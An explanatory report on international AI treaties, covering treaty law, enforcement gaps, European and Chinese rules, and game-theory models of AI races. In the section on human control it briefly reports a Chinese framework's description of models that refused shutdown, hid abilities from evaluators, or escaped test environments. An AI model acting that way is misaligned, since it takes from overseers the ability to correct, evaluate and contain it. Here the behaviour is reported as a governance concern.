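# Enforceable international treaties on AI with states and companies that do not share European ethical guidelines

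## What makes an international agreement on AI binding

An international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) is a written agreement in which states accept legal duties about how people build or use AI. The European Union sets out its own rules mainly in the ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, which an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019, and the AI Act, a binding law of 2024. Many of the states and companies that develop the most capable systems are outside Europe, and some of them reject these rules or interpret them differently. It is unclear whether Europe and its partners can still conclude binding agreements with them, and how anyone could enforce those agreements. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, argued that technology leaders' own warnings about AI demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate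 it.

### Treaties and declarations

The basic rules on making and keeping treaties are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which has been in force since 1980. The United Nations counts 119 parties to it, meaning states that have consented to be bound by the convention and for which it is in force. The convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation", so an agreement's title does not determine whether it is binding. The United Nations' *Definition of key terms used in the UN Treaty Collection* includes protocols, memoranda of understanding and even declarations among the names of binding instruments. In AI diplomacy, though, "declaration" usually means a joint political statement that creates no legal obligation.

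An international agreement is binding if the participants meant to bind themselves. The International Law Commission, the UN body of experts that works on codifying international law, is drafting guidance on how to tell. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, told the Commission on behalf of its drafting committee that a clause stating that an agreement is not legally binding is "normally sufficient" to show the participants' intention. The clause may not be sufficient if the rest of the text contradicts it, and the committee discussed the difficult case of an agreement that also has a clause on settling disputes. If an agreement has no non-binding clause, lawyers weigh all the evidence, including the circumstances of adoption and what the participants did afterwards. In a dispute between Somalia and Kenya, the International Court of Justice treated a document as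 binding even though the two governments had called it a memorandum of understanding. The committee's text is provisional, and the committee has postponed the full list of indicators to a later session.

### From negotiation to withdrawal

Negotiators first agree on a text. All participating states must consent to it, except at an international conference, where two thirds of those voting are enough unless they choose another rule. A large conference could therefore adopt an AI treaty over the objections of the United States or China. But the treaty would not bind either country, because under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention a treaty creates no obligations for a non-party without its consent.

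The next step is signature, which usually has limited legal effect. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains that when a treaty requires ratification, signature only expresses willingness to continue the treaty-making process. The signatory must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but a government can end that duty by making clear that it will not become a party.

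Ratification is the formal act, after signature, by which a state consents to be bound. Many governments need their parliament's approval first. A state that has ratified may still not be bound for years, because a treaty enters into force on the terms in its text, and most large treaties require a minimum number of ratifications. If the text sets no terms, every negotiating state must consent, so each has a veto. For the Council of Europe's AI convention, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, but only one ratification, the EU's, and no entry into force.

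A state that accepts most of a treaty can try to opt out of the rest through a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes certain provisions for itself. For example, a government might ratify an AI treaty but reserve the right to use live facial recognition in policing. A reservation is inadmissible if the treaty forbids it or if it is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Otherwise the other parties normally have twelve months to object, and silence counts as acceptance. The reservation releases the reserving state and the other parties from the provision to the same extent in their dealings with each other. A stricter rule requires every party to accept the reservation when a treaty has only a few parties and each consents only because the whole text applies to all. A cap on the size of AI training runs, agreed among three or four leading powers, would probably fall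 under this stricter rule.

Once a treaty is in force, the parties must perform it in good faith, and none may use its own national law to excuse a failure to do so. A party can leave as the treaty allows or with the consent of all the others. If the treaty has no provision on leaving, a party may leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. Article 62 also covers a "fundamental change of circumstances", but only if the parties did not foresee the change and it radically transforms the duties still to be performed. A government would find it hard to invoke this article over rapid technical progress, because anyone negotiating about AI expects the technology to change fast. Drafters who want limits to loosen or tighten with the technology have to write that into the treaty.

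### Why no world authority enforces treaties

No international body has the power over states that national courts and police have over citizens. The Charter of the United Nations bars the organisation from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state". It makes an exception for enforcement measures by the Security Council, but China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto them. The Council therefore could not act against China or the United States, the two leading AI powers, for breaking an AI treaty unless the state concerned allowed it.

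The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, issues judgments that bind the states in a case. It cannot open a case itself, and it can hear one only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. States can do this in three ways. They can jointly refer a particular dispute to the Court. They can include a clause in a treaty that sends future disputes about that treaty to the Court, as more than 300 treaties do. Or they can file a general declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction towards any other state that has done the same.

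General declarations accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice are of little help with the states that matter most for AI. The American Society of International Law's *International Law in Brief* (2026) put the number of states with such a declaration at 75 of 193 UN members after Iceland joined. The Court's list, *Declarations recognizing the jurisdiction of the Court as compulsory* (2022), included the United Kingdom but not Russia. The World Factbook records no declaration by China, and the United States ended its own in 1986. States can also weaken a declaration without withdrawing it. In 2023 Canada began to require six months' written notice before another state may sue it. Penny (2026), in *Compulsory in Name Only*, regards this and Canada's other reservations together as an effective withdrawal. It is also uncommon for states to refer a dispute to the Court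 jointly after it has begun. A former president of the Court, in a speech published by the Council of Europe, put such referrals at about 15% of contentious cases. If the parties to an AI treaty want a court to settle their disputes, they should name it in the treaty before a dispute arises.

The remaining means of enforcement is the parties' own response. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a material breach, meaning an unlawful repudiation or the violation of an essential provision, lets the other side of a two-party treaty suspend or end it. If the treaty has more parties, the others can do so by unanimous agreement, and a party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any single party may also suspend its own duties if the breach "radically changes the position of every party". This condition fits arms control and would plausibly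 fit limits on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, because a state that secretly broke the limits could get ahead of every state that kept to them. International law also permits some countermeasures outside the treaty. An agreement is self-enforcing when the prospect of such responses makes each party prefer to keep it.

### Binding, verifiable, enforced, effective

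People debating AI treaties often treat four different properties as one. An agreement can have any one of them without the others, as these invented examples show.

| Property | Meaning | An example with this property alone |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | A breach violates international law | A treaty in force bans AI assistance with designing pathogens; nobody can check, nobody reacts to breaches, and laboratories carry on as before |
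| Verifiable | Others can find out whether a state keeps the agreement | A political statement caps the number of giant data centres; satellites can count them, yet states build past the cap and nobody responds |
| Enforced | Others make a breach costly or put an end to it | Several governments impose tariffs on a state they merely suspect of ignoring a political pledge, and it does not change course |
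| Effective | Behaviour differs from what it would have been without the agreement | Two leaders agree informally to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions; nobody can check or threatens anything, but both armed forces drop their plans |

An agreement can be enforced without being legally binding. Oyarzabal (2024), a member of the Law Commission, warned in *Statement on the First Report on Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* against equating "non-binding" with "not enforceable". Governments can punish a broken political promise by withholding trade, technology or trust. A binding text mainly changes which responses are lawful and how openly a state can defend its own breach.

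Technical research on AI agreements separates verification from enforcement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Enforcement is the response to what verification finds. The paper proposes that the two together should make violations far more expensive, for example by making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls verification essential to timely and effective enforcement, but acknowledges that a procedure may not detect a violation directly, because a cheating party might refuse to cooperate. The other parties would then have to judge how strongly the refusal suggests a violation, which technical methods cannot settle.

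*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an agreement that states would verify through AI chips, but that the chips would not enforce. States would add security features to at least a significant fraction of their data-centre AI chips and use these features to prove to one another that they were following common rules. The deterrent to violations would be retaliation by other states, probably including an end to their own compliance. In the paper's alternative design, the chips would directly enforce an international set of rules.

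Effectiveness is the hardest of the four to establish, because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the agreement. Even perfect compliance is weak evidence of effectiveness if the parties promised only what they already intended to do.

### How treaties reach companies

Private companies build most frontier models, but they cannot be parties to a treaty between states. They also cannot appear before the International Court of Justice, although a government may take up a claim on behalf of one of its nationals. Fife reported that the Law Commission's drafting committee excluded private entities even from its work on non-binding agreements. International bodies do make agreements with companies, such as the framework cooperation agreement on human rights and AI that the Council of Europe announced with Microsoft in October 2026. That agreement is not a treaty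 under the Vienna Convention's definition because Microsoft is not a state.

A treaty duty reaches a company through national law. The state ratifies the treaty, then passes a law or adapts an existing one. A national authority supervises the companies within its jurisdiction, and it or a court penalises those that disobey. A company that breaks the rule has violated national law. The state has violated the treaty only if it failed to do what it promised, for instance because it never passed the law, even if its parliament was deadlocked. The AI Act is the law through which the EU will apply the Council of Europe convention's duties to private actors, according to the EU's declaration in the Dutch Treaty Database. Ukraine, on signing, promised "other appropriate measures" without specifying them.

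Legally, a company's ethical outlook matters less than the decisions of the states where it operates. If its home state stays outside a treaty, the parties can still regulate what the company does on their territory, as the AI Act does with foreign companies that sell in the EU. However, they cannot use the treaty to oblige the home state to supervise what the company develops there.

### Shared values and shared interests

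The preamble of the Vienna Convention describes treaties as a means of cooperation among nations "whatever their constitutional and social systems". Disagreement about ethics is therefore no legal obstacle to a treaty, but whether it is a political obstacle depends on the treaty's purpose.

Some agreements, such as the Council of Europe's AI convention, require shared values. The convention aims to make the use of AI "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law" (Council of Europe, 2026). A government that does not accept those principles at home has little reason to join, and it gains nothing from other states' compliance. Other agreements require only a shared interest in avoiding some outcome, such as losing control of an advanced AI system, terrorists using one to make weapons, or an accident that sets off a military crisis. A state that rejects every European rule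 on surveillance can still want to avoid all of these.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue from self-interest alone that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. There is some historical support for this idea. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) says that states accepted nuclear inspections, which they might otherwise have seen as costly or as an intrusion on sovereignty, because they strongly believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites the Cuban Missile Crisis as an example of a shock that can lead rivals to cooperate deeply and fairly quickly.

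The weak point is whether governments hold a comparable belief about AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* infers that they would, partly because leading AI figures in the United States and China signed a 2023 statement, and partly because it assumes that states willing to negotiate would share the concern. But the signatures do not commit either government, and the assumption takes for granted that states are willing to negotiate, which is what is most in doubt.

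The difference also affects enforcement. If one state breaks a limit on dangerous AI, the others can threaten to drop their own restraint, which has force because the violator wants that restraint to continue. This threat makes no sense in a rights treaty, because no government would put pressure on another by letting AI systems discriminate against its own citizens. For treaties of a humanitarian character, Article 60 of the Vienna Convention also forbids suspending provisions that protect people. Expelling the violator is a poor substitute because its people lose the treaty's protection against later abuses. This happened in Russia, which ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022, six months after its exclusion from the Council of Europe, according to the Council's *Russia ceases to be party to the European Convention on Human Rights* (2022). The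 record of arms control is therefore a poor guide to whether a treaty on rights in AI would work, as is the record of human rights treaties to whether one on catastrophic risks would.

### The evidence and the questions it can answer

No enforceable AI treaty between rival powers exists to study, so the evidence on whether one is feasible is indirect. Each kind answers a different question:

- Comparing official texts can establish where European rules and those of other states overlap, though not whether governments act on what they have written.
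- Game theory can identify the conditions under which rivals would keep an agreement that nobody enforces from above.
- The history of treaties between rivals can reveal which inspections and penalties hostile governments have accepted, and what happened after a breach.
- Statistical studies can estimate how often treaties and sanctions change behaviour across many cases.
- The AI agreements signed or discussed so far indicate what governments will currently put their names to.
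- Engineering research can determine which violations an inspector could detect, and at what cost.
- Draft treaties and legal analysis can clarify which responses to a breach the law allows.
- Experience with regulating foreign companies can indicate how much Europe can achieve when a firm's home state refuses to join.

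## What European guidelines require and where other states differ

### The seven requirements and the banned practices

Europe has both voluntary and binding ethical rules for AI. The voluntary rules are the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group. They state that AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and list seven requirements. Most of these requirements have a close counterpart in the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

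| Requirement | Core of the European guidelines | Closest counterpart in the Chinese plan |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People make informed decisions, keep their fundamental rights and oversee the system | AI should be controllable; nothing on fundamental rights |
| Technical robustness and safety | Secure, accurate and reliable systems with a fallback plan | Risk assessment, testing and emergency response |
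| Privacy and data governance | Respect for privacy; control over data quality and access | Protection of privacy; better standards for personal data |
| Transparency | Traceable, explainable systems; people know when they are dealing with AI | More interpretability and transparency; traceable AI services |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | No unfair bias; access for everyone | Elimination of algorithmic bias; attention to women, children and poorer countries |
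| Societal and environmental well-being | Benefit to present and future generations and to the environment | Energy and water efficiency standards; low-power chips |
| Accountability | Audits, and redress for people whom a system harms | Regular safety assessments in public services; nothing on redress |

Under the European guidelines, privacy and fair treatment are individual rights, and people should be able to complain when a system violates them. The Chinese plan presents them as aims that governments pursue for people while "respecting national sovereignty". It does not mention human rights or military AI.

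The binding set is the AI Act. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, in *Prohibited practices*, explains that the practices it bans "inherently violate fundamental rights and Union values". Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited AI that:

- manipulates people through subliminal or deceptive techniques and so causes significant harm;
- exploits a person's age, disability or social situation, with the same result;
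- scores people on their behaviour or personality, if the score leads to treatment that is disproportionate or unrelated to the original context;
- predicts that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits;
- builds facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras;
- infers emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
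- uses biometric data to deduce an individual's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation;
- identifies people live and at a distance in public places for the police, with three exceptions.

An amending law of 2026 added a ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. According to Paul, Weiss, in *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the ban covers tools built for this purpose and systems that foreseeably produce such images because the provider has not taken adequate safety measures. These practices must stop by 2 December 2026. This ban is probably the easiest item on the list to turn into a treaty, since a US federal law of 2025 already makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of real people without consent, and Chinese law bans all pornography.

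### How other governments describe their aims

China's current statement on AI risk is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, guided the work. The framework gives development and safety equal weight in one clause, then makes promoting AI innovation the first priority in the next. Wen Yuheng, a Chinese law scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), described the framework as a benchmark that regulators may follow, though it is not mandatory. A separate set of TC260 ethics guidelines, summarised in SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines*, also creates no new rules.

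China's binding rules are better evidence of which values it enforces. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, concluded that control over politically sensitive content had been the main driver of those rules, while privacy, discrimination and effects on jobs had played a supplementary role.

The US federal government objects less to the content of European ethical guidelines than to making them compulsory. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) called the administration's position "voluntary, security-focused, adoption-first". A June 2026 executive order invites developers of the most capable models to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, and expressly rules out any mandatory licence or permit.

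Russia, India and the United Arab Emirates have all issued principles that resemble Europe's. Russian companies signed a national code of AI ethics in 2021. The Emirates' 2024 charter includes human oversight, privacy and the avoidance of bias. India's 2025 guidelines also include these in substance, but one of their seven principles is "innovation over restraint". All three documents are voluntary.

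### Biometric surveillance

The European expert group singled out biometric identification as a critical concern in 2019, as Biometric Update reported in *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI published by European Commission*. The AI Act still lets member states allow live facial recognition by the police, but only to search for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed crimes that carry at least four years in prison. A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency the police may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours and delete everything if it is refused.

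China also regulates facial recognition, mostly when businesses use it. Rules in force since June 2025 require companies to offer an alternative to face scans. China's privacy law permits cameras in public places for public security. India's 2023 data protection law lets the central government exempt its own agencies. Dubai's police run a citywide camera network with facial recognition. The United States has no federal statute on police use of facial recognition, although some states and cities restrict it. Russian police used the technology to find and arrest a man who had protested alone on the Moscow metro. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that this violated his rights to privacy and free expression, but by then Russia had left the European Convention.

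Europe departs from its own standard. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security. In 2025 Hungary's parliament allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned Pride marches. Article 5 of the Act does not stop a European company from exporting a system it is barred from selling in the EU. Amnesty International reported in 2020 that French, Swedish and Dutch companies had sold surveillance technology to Chinese public bodies.

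The largest departure is the delay to the rules for high-risk systems, which are legal but subject to duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. The amending law moved the start of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses in areas such as biometrics, policing, migration and employment, and to August 2028 for AI built into products. Police searches of recorded footage count as high-risk, so the AI Act's safeguards for them are delayed too. White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, attributed the delay to unfinished technical standards and guidelines. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of the EU, where the member states' ministers meet, presented the law as a step towards a more competitive Europe. Agence Europe reported in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that the Greens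 and the Left in the European Parliament objected that the EU had "yielded to blackmail", while several groups to their right wanted to simplify more.

A treaty against all police facial recognition would therefore go further than the EU's own law, and few governments would join. A treaty with the EU's exceptions might attract more. China would still have difficulty requiring an independent body to approve each use, because its courts answer to the Communist Party. Europeans and the Chinese government may well agree that police should use facial recognition to find abducted children, but disagree on whether anyone should be able to refuse the police permission.

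### Control of political content

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services open to the public to uphold "core socialist values". The rules also forbid content that incites the subversion of state power or damages national unity. The AI Act has no equivalent provisions. European law restricts some speech, and Article 5 of the Act bans manipulative AI that causes significant harm, but a chatbot in Europe may criticise the government.

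The disagreement is easy to miss in a treaty text because China treats political content as a safety issue. TC260's framework lists the output of illegal information as a security failure, alongside hallucinations and hidden backdoors. If a treaty only required its parties to test models for safety, China could count its censorship tests towards compliance, and European governments could end up endorsing them. Drafters can avoid this by naming the dangers to test for, such as help with building biological weapons.

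The United States rejects both approaches in principle. Its federal policy since 2025 has been that AI should be free of ideological bias. But a presidential order of July 2025 requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and neutral, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out. Companies can still offer other models to everyone else, so the order is much narrower than China's rules. Russia's position is closer to China's. In 2023 President Putin complained that Western models ignored Russian culture, and he called for Russian ones.

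The EU and China both require providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. China's requirement has applied since September 2025 and the EU's since August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December 2026 for systems already on the EU market. Their motives differ, since labels help European users judge what they see but also help Chinese authorities trace a forbidden text to its source. The two could agree on compatible labels without settling which purpose is right, though such an agreement could make tracing easier for governments that persecute critics.

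### Military use

The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes, so the EU has no binding rules on military AI to offer as a model. Member states' armed forces, like all armed forces, remain subject to the laws of war.

Almost every government accepts that humans should remain responsible for the use of force, but their definitions differ. China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons. However, its definition of an unacceptable weapon includes that nobody can stop it once it has started and that it kills indiscriminately. On a strict reading, the ban would not cover a weapon with an off switch, and few armies want a weapon without one. The US Defense Department's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each strike. In a June 2026 memorandum,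 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. Tanner and colleagues reported that the memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

In November 2023, 164 states voted for the first resolution on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. Russia and India were among the five that voted against it, and China and the United Arab Emirates abstained. The resolution only expressed concern and asked for a report. The vote probably split this way because states that expect to need such weapons are reluctant to give them up. It did not split along ethical traditions, since India is a democracy and voted with Russia.

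### Human control of advanced models

European and Chinese wording is closest on human control. Human oversight is the first of the seven European requirements, and the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI treats loss of control as one of four systemic risks. China's Framework 3.0 requires that AI always remain under human control. It describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from evaluators or broke out of a test environment into real systems, and it warns that AI's ability to improve itself could put the technology beyond human prediction and control. It also calls for work on common international norms against catastrophic risks. Sheehan and Singer noted that the previous version, from 2025, had already proposed "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

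It is less clear that the governments mean the same thing. Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Someone with that view may want off switches and strict permissions for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) but see no reason to limit how capable models become. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the US developer Anthropic, proposed pacing frontier AI development worldwide. An analyst at the research firm Omdia told The News International, in *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by US companies, and described AI as a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing. The framework also lists other countries' export controls among the risks to AI safety, because they can cut off the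 supply of chips and software. These objections are about American power, and a Chinese government that shared all European values could raise them too.

Practice lags behind the wording everywhere. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China gave development more weight than risk in both rhetoric and practice, and trailed the United States in testing for frontier risks. The American arrangement for access before release is voluntary. Europe has postponed some duties, including its detailed requirement for human oversight of high-risk systems. Columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, urged China and the United States to slow the race and to open direct channels for their companies and researchers to share safety information. The channels would be easier to agree on than a slowdown, because they require only that each side worry about accidents.

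### How much formal agreement already exists

In 2021 all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. China and Russia were among them; the United States was not a member at the time. The text is more categorical than the AI Act in places. It states that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes" and that, as a rule, humans should not cede life and death decisions to them. However, a recommendation creates no treaty obligations, and this one does not define mass surveillance, so a government can endorse it and still deny that its own cameras are used for mass surveillance.

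The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024 without a vote. The United States proposed the first, on safe and trustworthy AI, and China was among more than 120 co-sponsors. China proposed the second, on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, and the United States co-sponsored it. The American resolution calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law. China thus co-sponsored a human rights commitment that does not appear in the plan it published a year later. Both resolutions exclude military AI.

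*The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) found a similar pattern in 84 documents from governments, companies and other organisations, before governments began to regulate generative AI. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84, and documents that shared a principle often differed on what it meant, why it mattered and who should act on it. African and South American countries were barely represented in the sample except through international organisations.

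Counting shared words therefore overstates agreement. It can also understate it, since a government that publishes no principles may still restrain its police or army. Published texts show a negotiator what a government is willing to say publicly, and sometimes what it refuses to put in writing. Learning what it does requires other evidence, such as court cases, procurement records and inspections. This is also true of Europe, where someone reading the AI Act as adopted in 2024 would not know that many of its duties do not apply yet.

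### Whether differences in values block agreement

In *Digital Empires*, the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2023) distinguishes a market-driven American model, a state-driven Chinese model and a rights-driven European model. If these models express settled beliefs about what governments may do to people, a common treaty will either contain no substantive obligations or require one side to give up something basic. China's rules on political content are good evidence for this view. The Communist Party regards control of information as a condition of its rule, and no concession Europe could offer in an AI treaty would be worth as much to it.

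*Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh et al., 2020) argues that people overestimate such differences, and that misunderstanding and mistrust between Europe and North America on one side and East Asia on the other do more damage than fundamental disagreement. It adds that cooperation does not require common standards in every area of AI, and that people can agree on a practical rule while disagreeing about the principle behind it. The labelling rules are an example. The paper's remedies, such as translating key documents and exchanging researchers, would help with misunderstandings, but much less where governments understand each other well and want different things.

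Opinions differ by sector as well as by culture. Before the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance, in July 2026, organisers consulted governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Tanner and colleagues reported that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first. On this question, European and Chinese safety researchers may have more in common with each other than with their own foreign ministries.

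Each view is right about some subjects. Differences in values are a real obstacle to a treaty on political content, or to one that gives individuals a remedy against the state for police surveillance. They are a minor obstacle to rules on sexual deepfakes, labelling or the reporting of accidents with advanced models. For limits on autonomous weapons and frontier models, the main obstacle is each power's fear of falling behind the others. That fear would remain even if all of them adopted the European guidelines.

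## What game theory says about agreements between rivals

Economists use game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, to study the fear of falling behind. They usually start from the prisoner's dilemma. Two states would both rather hold back together than race each other, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both race if they meet only once, but if they meet repeatedly, a state that cheats today can lose the other's restraint tomorrow, so an agreement can be self-enforcing.

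### A repeated game with imperfect inspection

Suppose two rivals, A and B, have agreed to limit frontier AI. In each round, say a year, each side either keeps to the limit or secretly races. The payoffs below are invented, with A's payoff first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In each round, inspectors catch a secret racer with probability p. If they do, both sides race in every later round. Each government values a payoff in the next round at d times the same payoff now, where d is between 0 and 1. A low d can reflect impatience or doubt that there will be a next round.

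Consider a government that cheats for one round and goes back to restraint if nobody notices:

1. It gains 5 − 3 = 2 in the current round.
2. With probability p the inspectors catch it, and it then gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round, a loss of 2 each time.
3. Seen from today, that stream of losses is worth 2d + 2d² + 2d³ + …, which adds up to 2d/(1 − d).
4. Cheating therefore does not pay if 2 ≤ p × 2d/(1 − d).
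5. Dividing by 2 and multiplying by (1 − d) gives 1 − d ≤ pd, which means d ≥ 1/(1 + p).

Cheating for longer repeats the same gamble, so the condition stays the same. The threat to race is credible because, if the other state races, a state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

If detection is certain (p = 1), restraint holds when d is at least 0.5. If inspectors catch only one in four cheats per round (p = 0.25), d must be at least 0.8. Even a patient government may fall short of that, because its d cannot exceed 0.8 if it sees a 20% chance each year that a breakthrough will permanently end the competition.

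This derivation does not require shared values, because each government scores the outcomes by its own standards. Fear of a race makes an agreement easier to sustain. If both governments rated mutual racing at −3 and holding back alone at −4, the required d at p = 0.25 would fall from 0.8 to about 0.57.

### When a short lead wins permanently

The result changes if a side that cheats for one round without being caught wins the competition and gets 5 in every later round. A cheater can then expect p × 1 + (1 − p) × 5, or 5 − 4p, per later round, against 3 for restraint. The condition becomes d ≥ 1/(2p). With certain detection the threshold is 0.5, but at p = 0.5 it reaches 1, and at p = 0.25 no degree of patience is enough. Patience stops helping because the gain from undetected cheating now lasts as long as the punishment for detected cheating. If a lead is decisive even after the other side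 discovers it, because any response comes too late, inspection cannot save the agreement.

AI might be such a case because AI systems increasingly do AI research, so a small lead could compound. But rivals copy each other's methods, and turning a better model into lasting military dominance takes time and hardware. The United States lost its monopoly on nuclear weapons after four years. A state with a secure nuclear arsenal would be hard to subdue with software alone, unless AI could find and disable the arsenal. There is no evidence so far that a lead of a few months would be permanent, but nobody can rule it out for much more capable systems. An agreement can fail even if the fear of a permanent lead is mistaken, because governments act on what they believe.

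### Models of AI races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that can finish first by skimping on safety. The danger grew with the number of teams and with their enmity, meaning how much each would mind another's victory. Enmity is one way in which a clash of values matters. The danger also grew with the teams' knowledge of one another's capabilities, because a team that sees a close rival knows it must cut corners to stay ahead. Openness without an agreement may therefore make a race more dangerous.

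*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a weighted share of its rival's. In this model, a country that pauses alone loses security at once, so both countries cut safety to the minimum. But the measure has no term for a catastrophe, so if the weight is 1, two equal rivals are no better off pausing together than racing together, and a treaty to pause would not benefit them.

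Other work includes the risk of catastrophe. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argued that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects the other to hold back too. With the payoffs above, cheating is worth less than 3 on average if a government sees more than a 40% chance that its own secret project will escape control and leave it with nothing. Reassuring that government about its rival then matters more than threatening it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium, as Martin and Kelly do for the United States and China. The optimists and pessimists differ mainly over what governments stand to lose, which cannot be settled by mathematics.

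*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), contains the most detailed model of an actual agreement. In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind it both pause work on more capable AI, while safety research continues. Compute, the computing power available for AI, keeps doubling every six months, so a secret programme advances faster the later it starts. If the follower started one at the beginning of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. It would need 8.6 months if it started after one year, and 5.7 if it started after two. The time to respond therefore falls by about half over two years, although the visible gap between the countries stays the same.

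A shorter response time requires more intensive monitoring, and neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the pause. In Gan's main example, this makes the agreement unsustainable after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 of the planned 36 months, while doubling the cost prevents it from starting. A verified commitment to equal safety research extends the agreement in the main example to 25.5 months, because it makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable.

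In this model, a 32% chance of catching the follower in time is enough to deter cheating at the start, because cheating is then no better for the follower than complying. However, a follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Few defence ministries would accept those odds, so a real agreement would probably need more monitoring than the model requires.

Closely matched rivals find it harder to agree. If the two countries are equally capable and any lead is enough to win, no amount of monitoring deters cheating. If winning takes a 12-month lead, the agreement can last 12.4 months, but if a six-month lead is enough, it cannot start. A government that expects its rival to catch up therefore has a reason to negotiate early.

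In Gan's model, too much fear can also undermine an agreement. In one version, a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, and the leader would rather stay paused than respond to cheating by racing, so its threat to race is not credible. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race survivable enough, and the agreement is then sustainable until month 10.4. When the risk is 28%, the threat is credible from the start, but the countries gain so little from a pause that the agreement ends almost immediately. These dates are illustrative, because the monitoring cost is assumed and Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control.

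The design of an agreement affects how much a party can gain by defecting. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* compares designs by how much each raises the first defector's chance of winning the AI race. It concludes that an agreement in which chips only verify compliance would probably be more stable than one in which they also enforce it, because a defector would struggle to build a large lead. Presumably, the complying side could resume development at once if its own chips did not restrict it.

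### Inspections that reveal too much

Rivals often refuse better inspection, even though it raises p. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains this with a model in which one state could arm and another monitors it. A deal requires monitoring that reveals enough to make secret arming unattractive, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it learns, by attacking or by building up its own forces.

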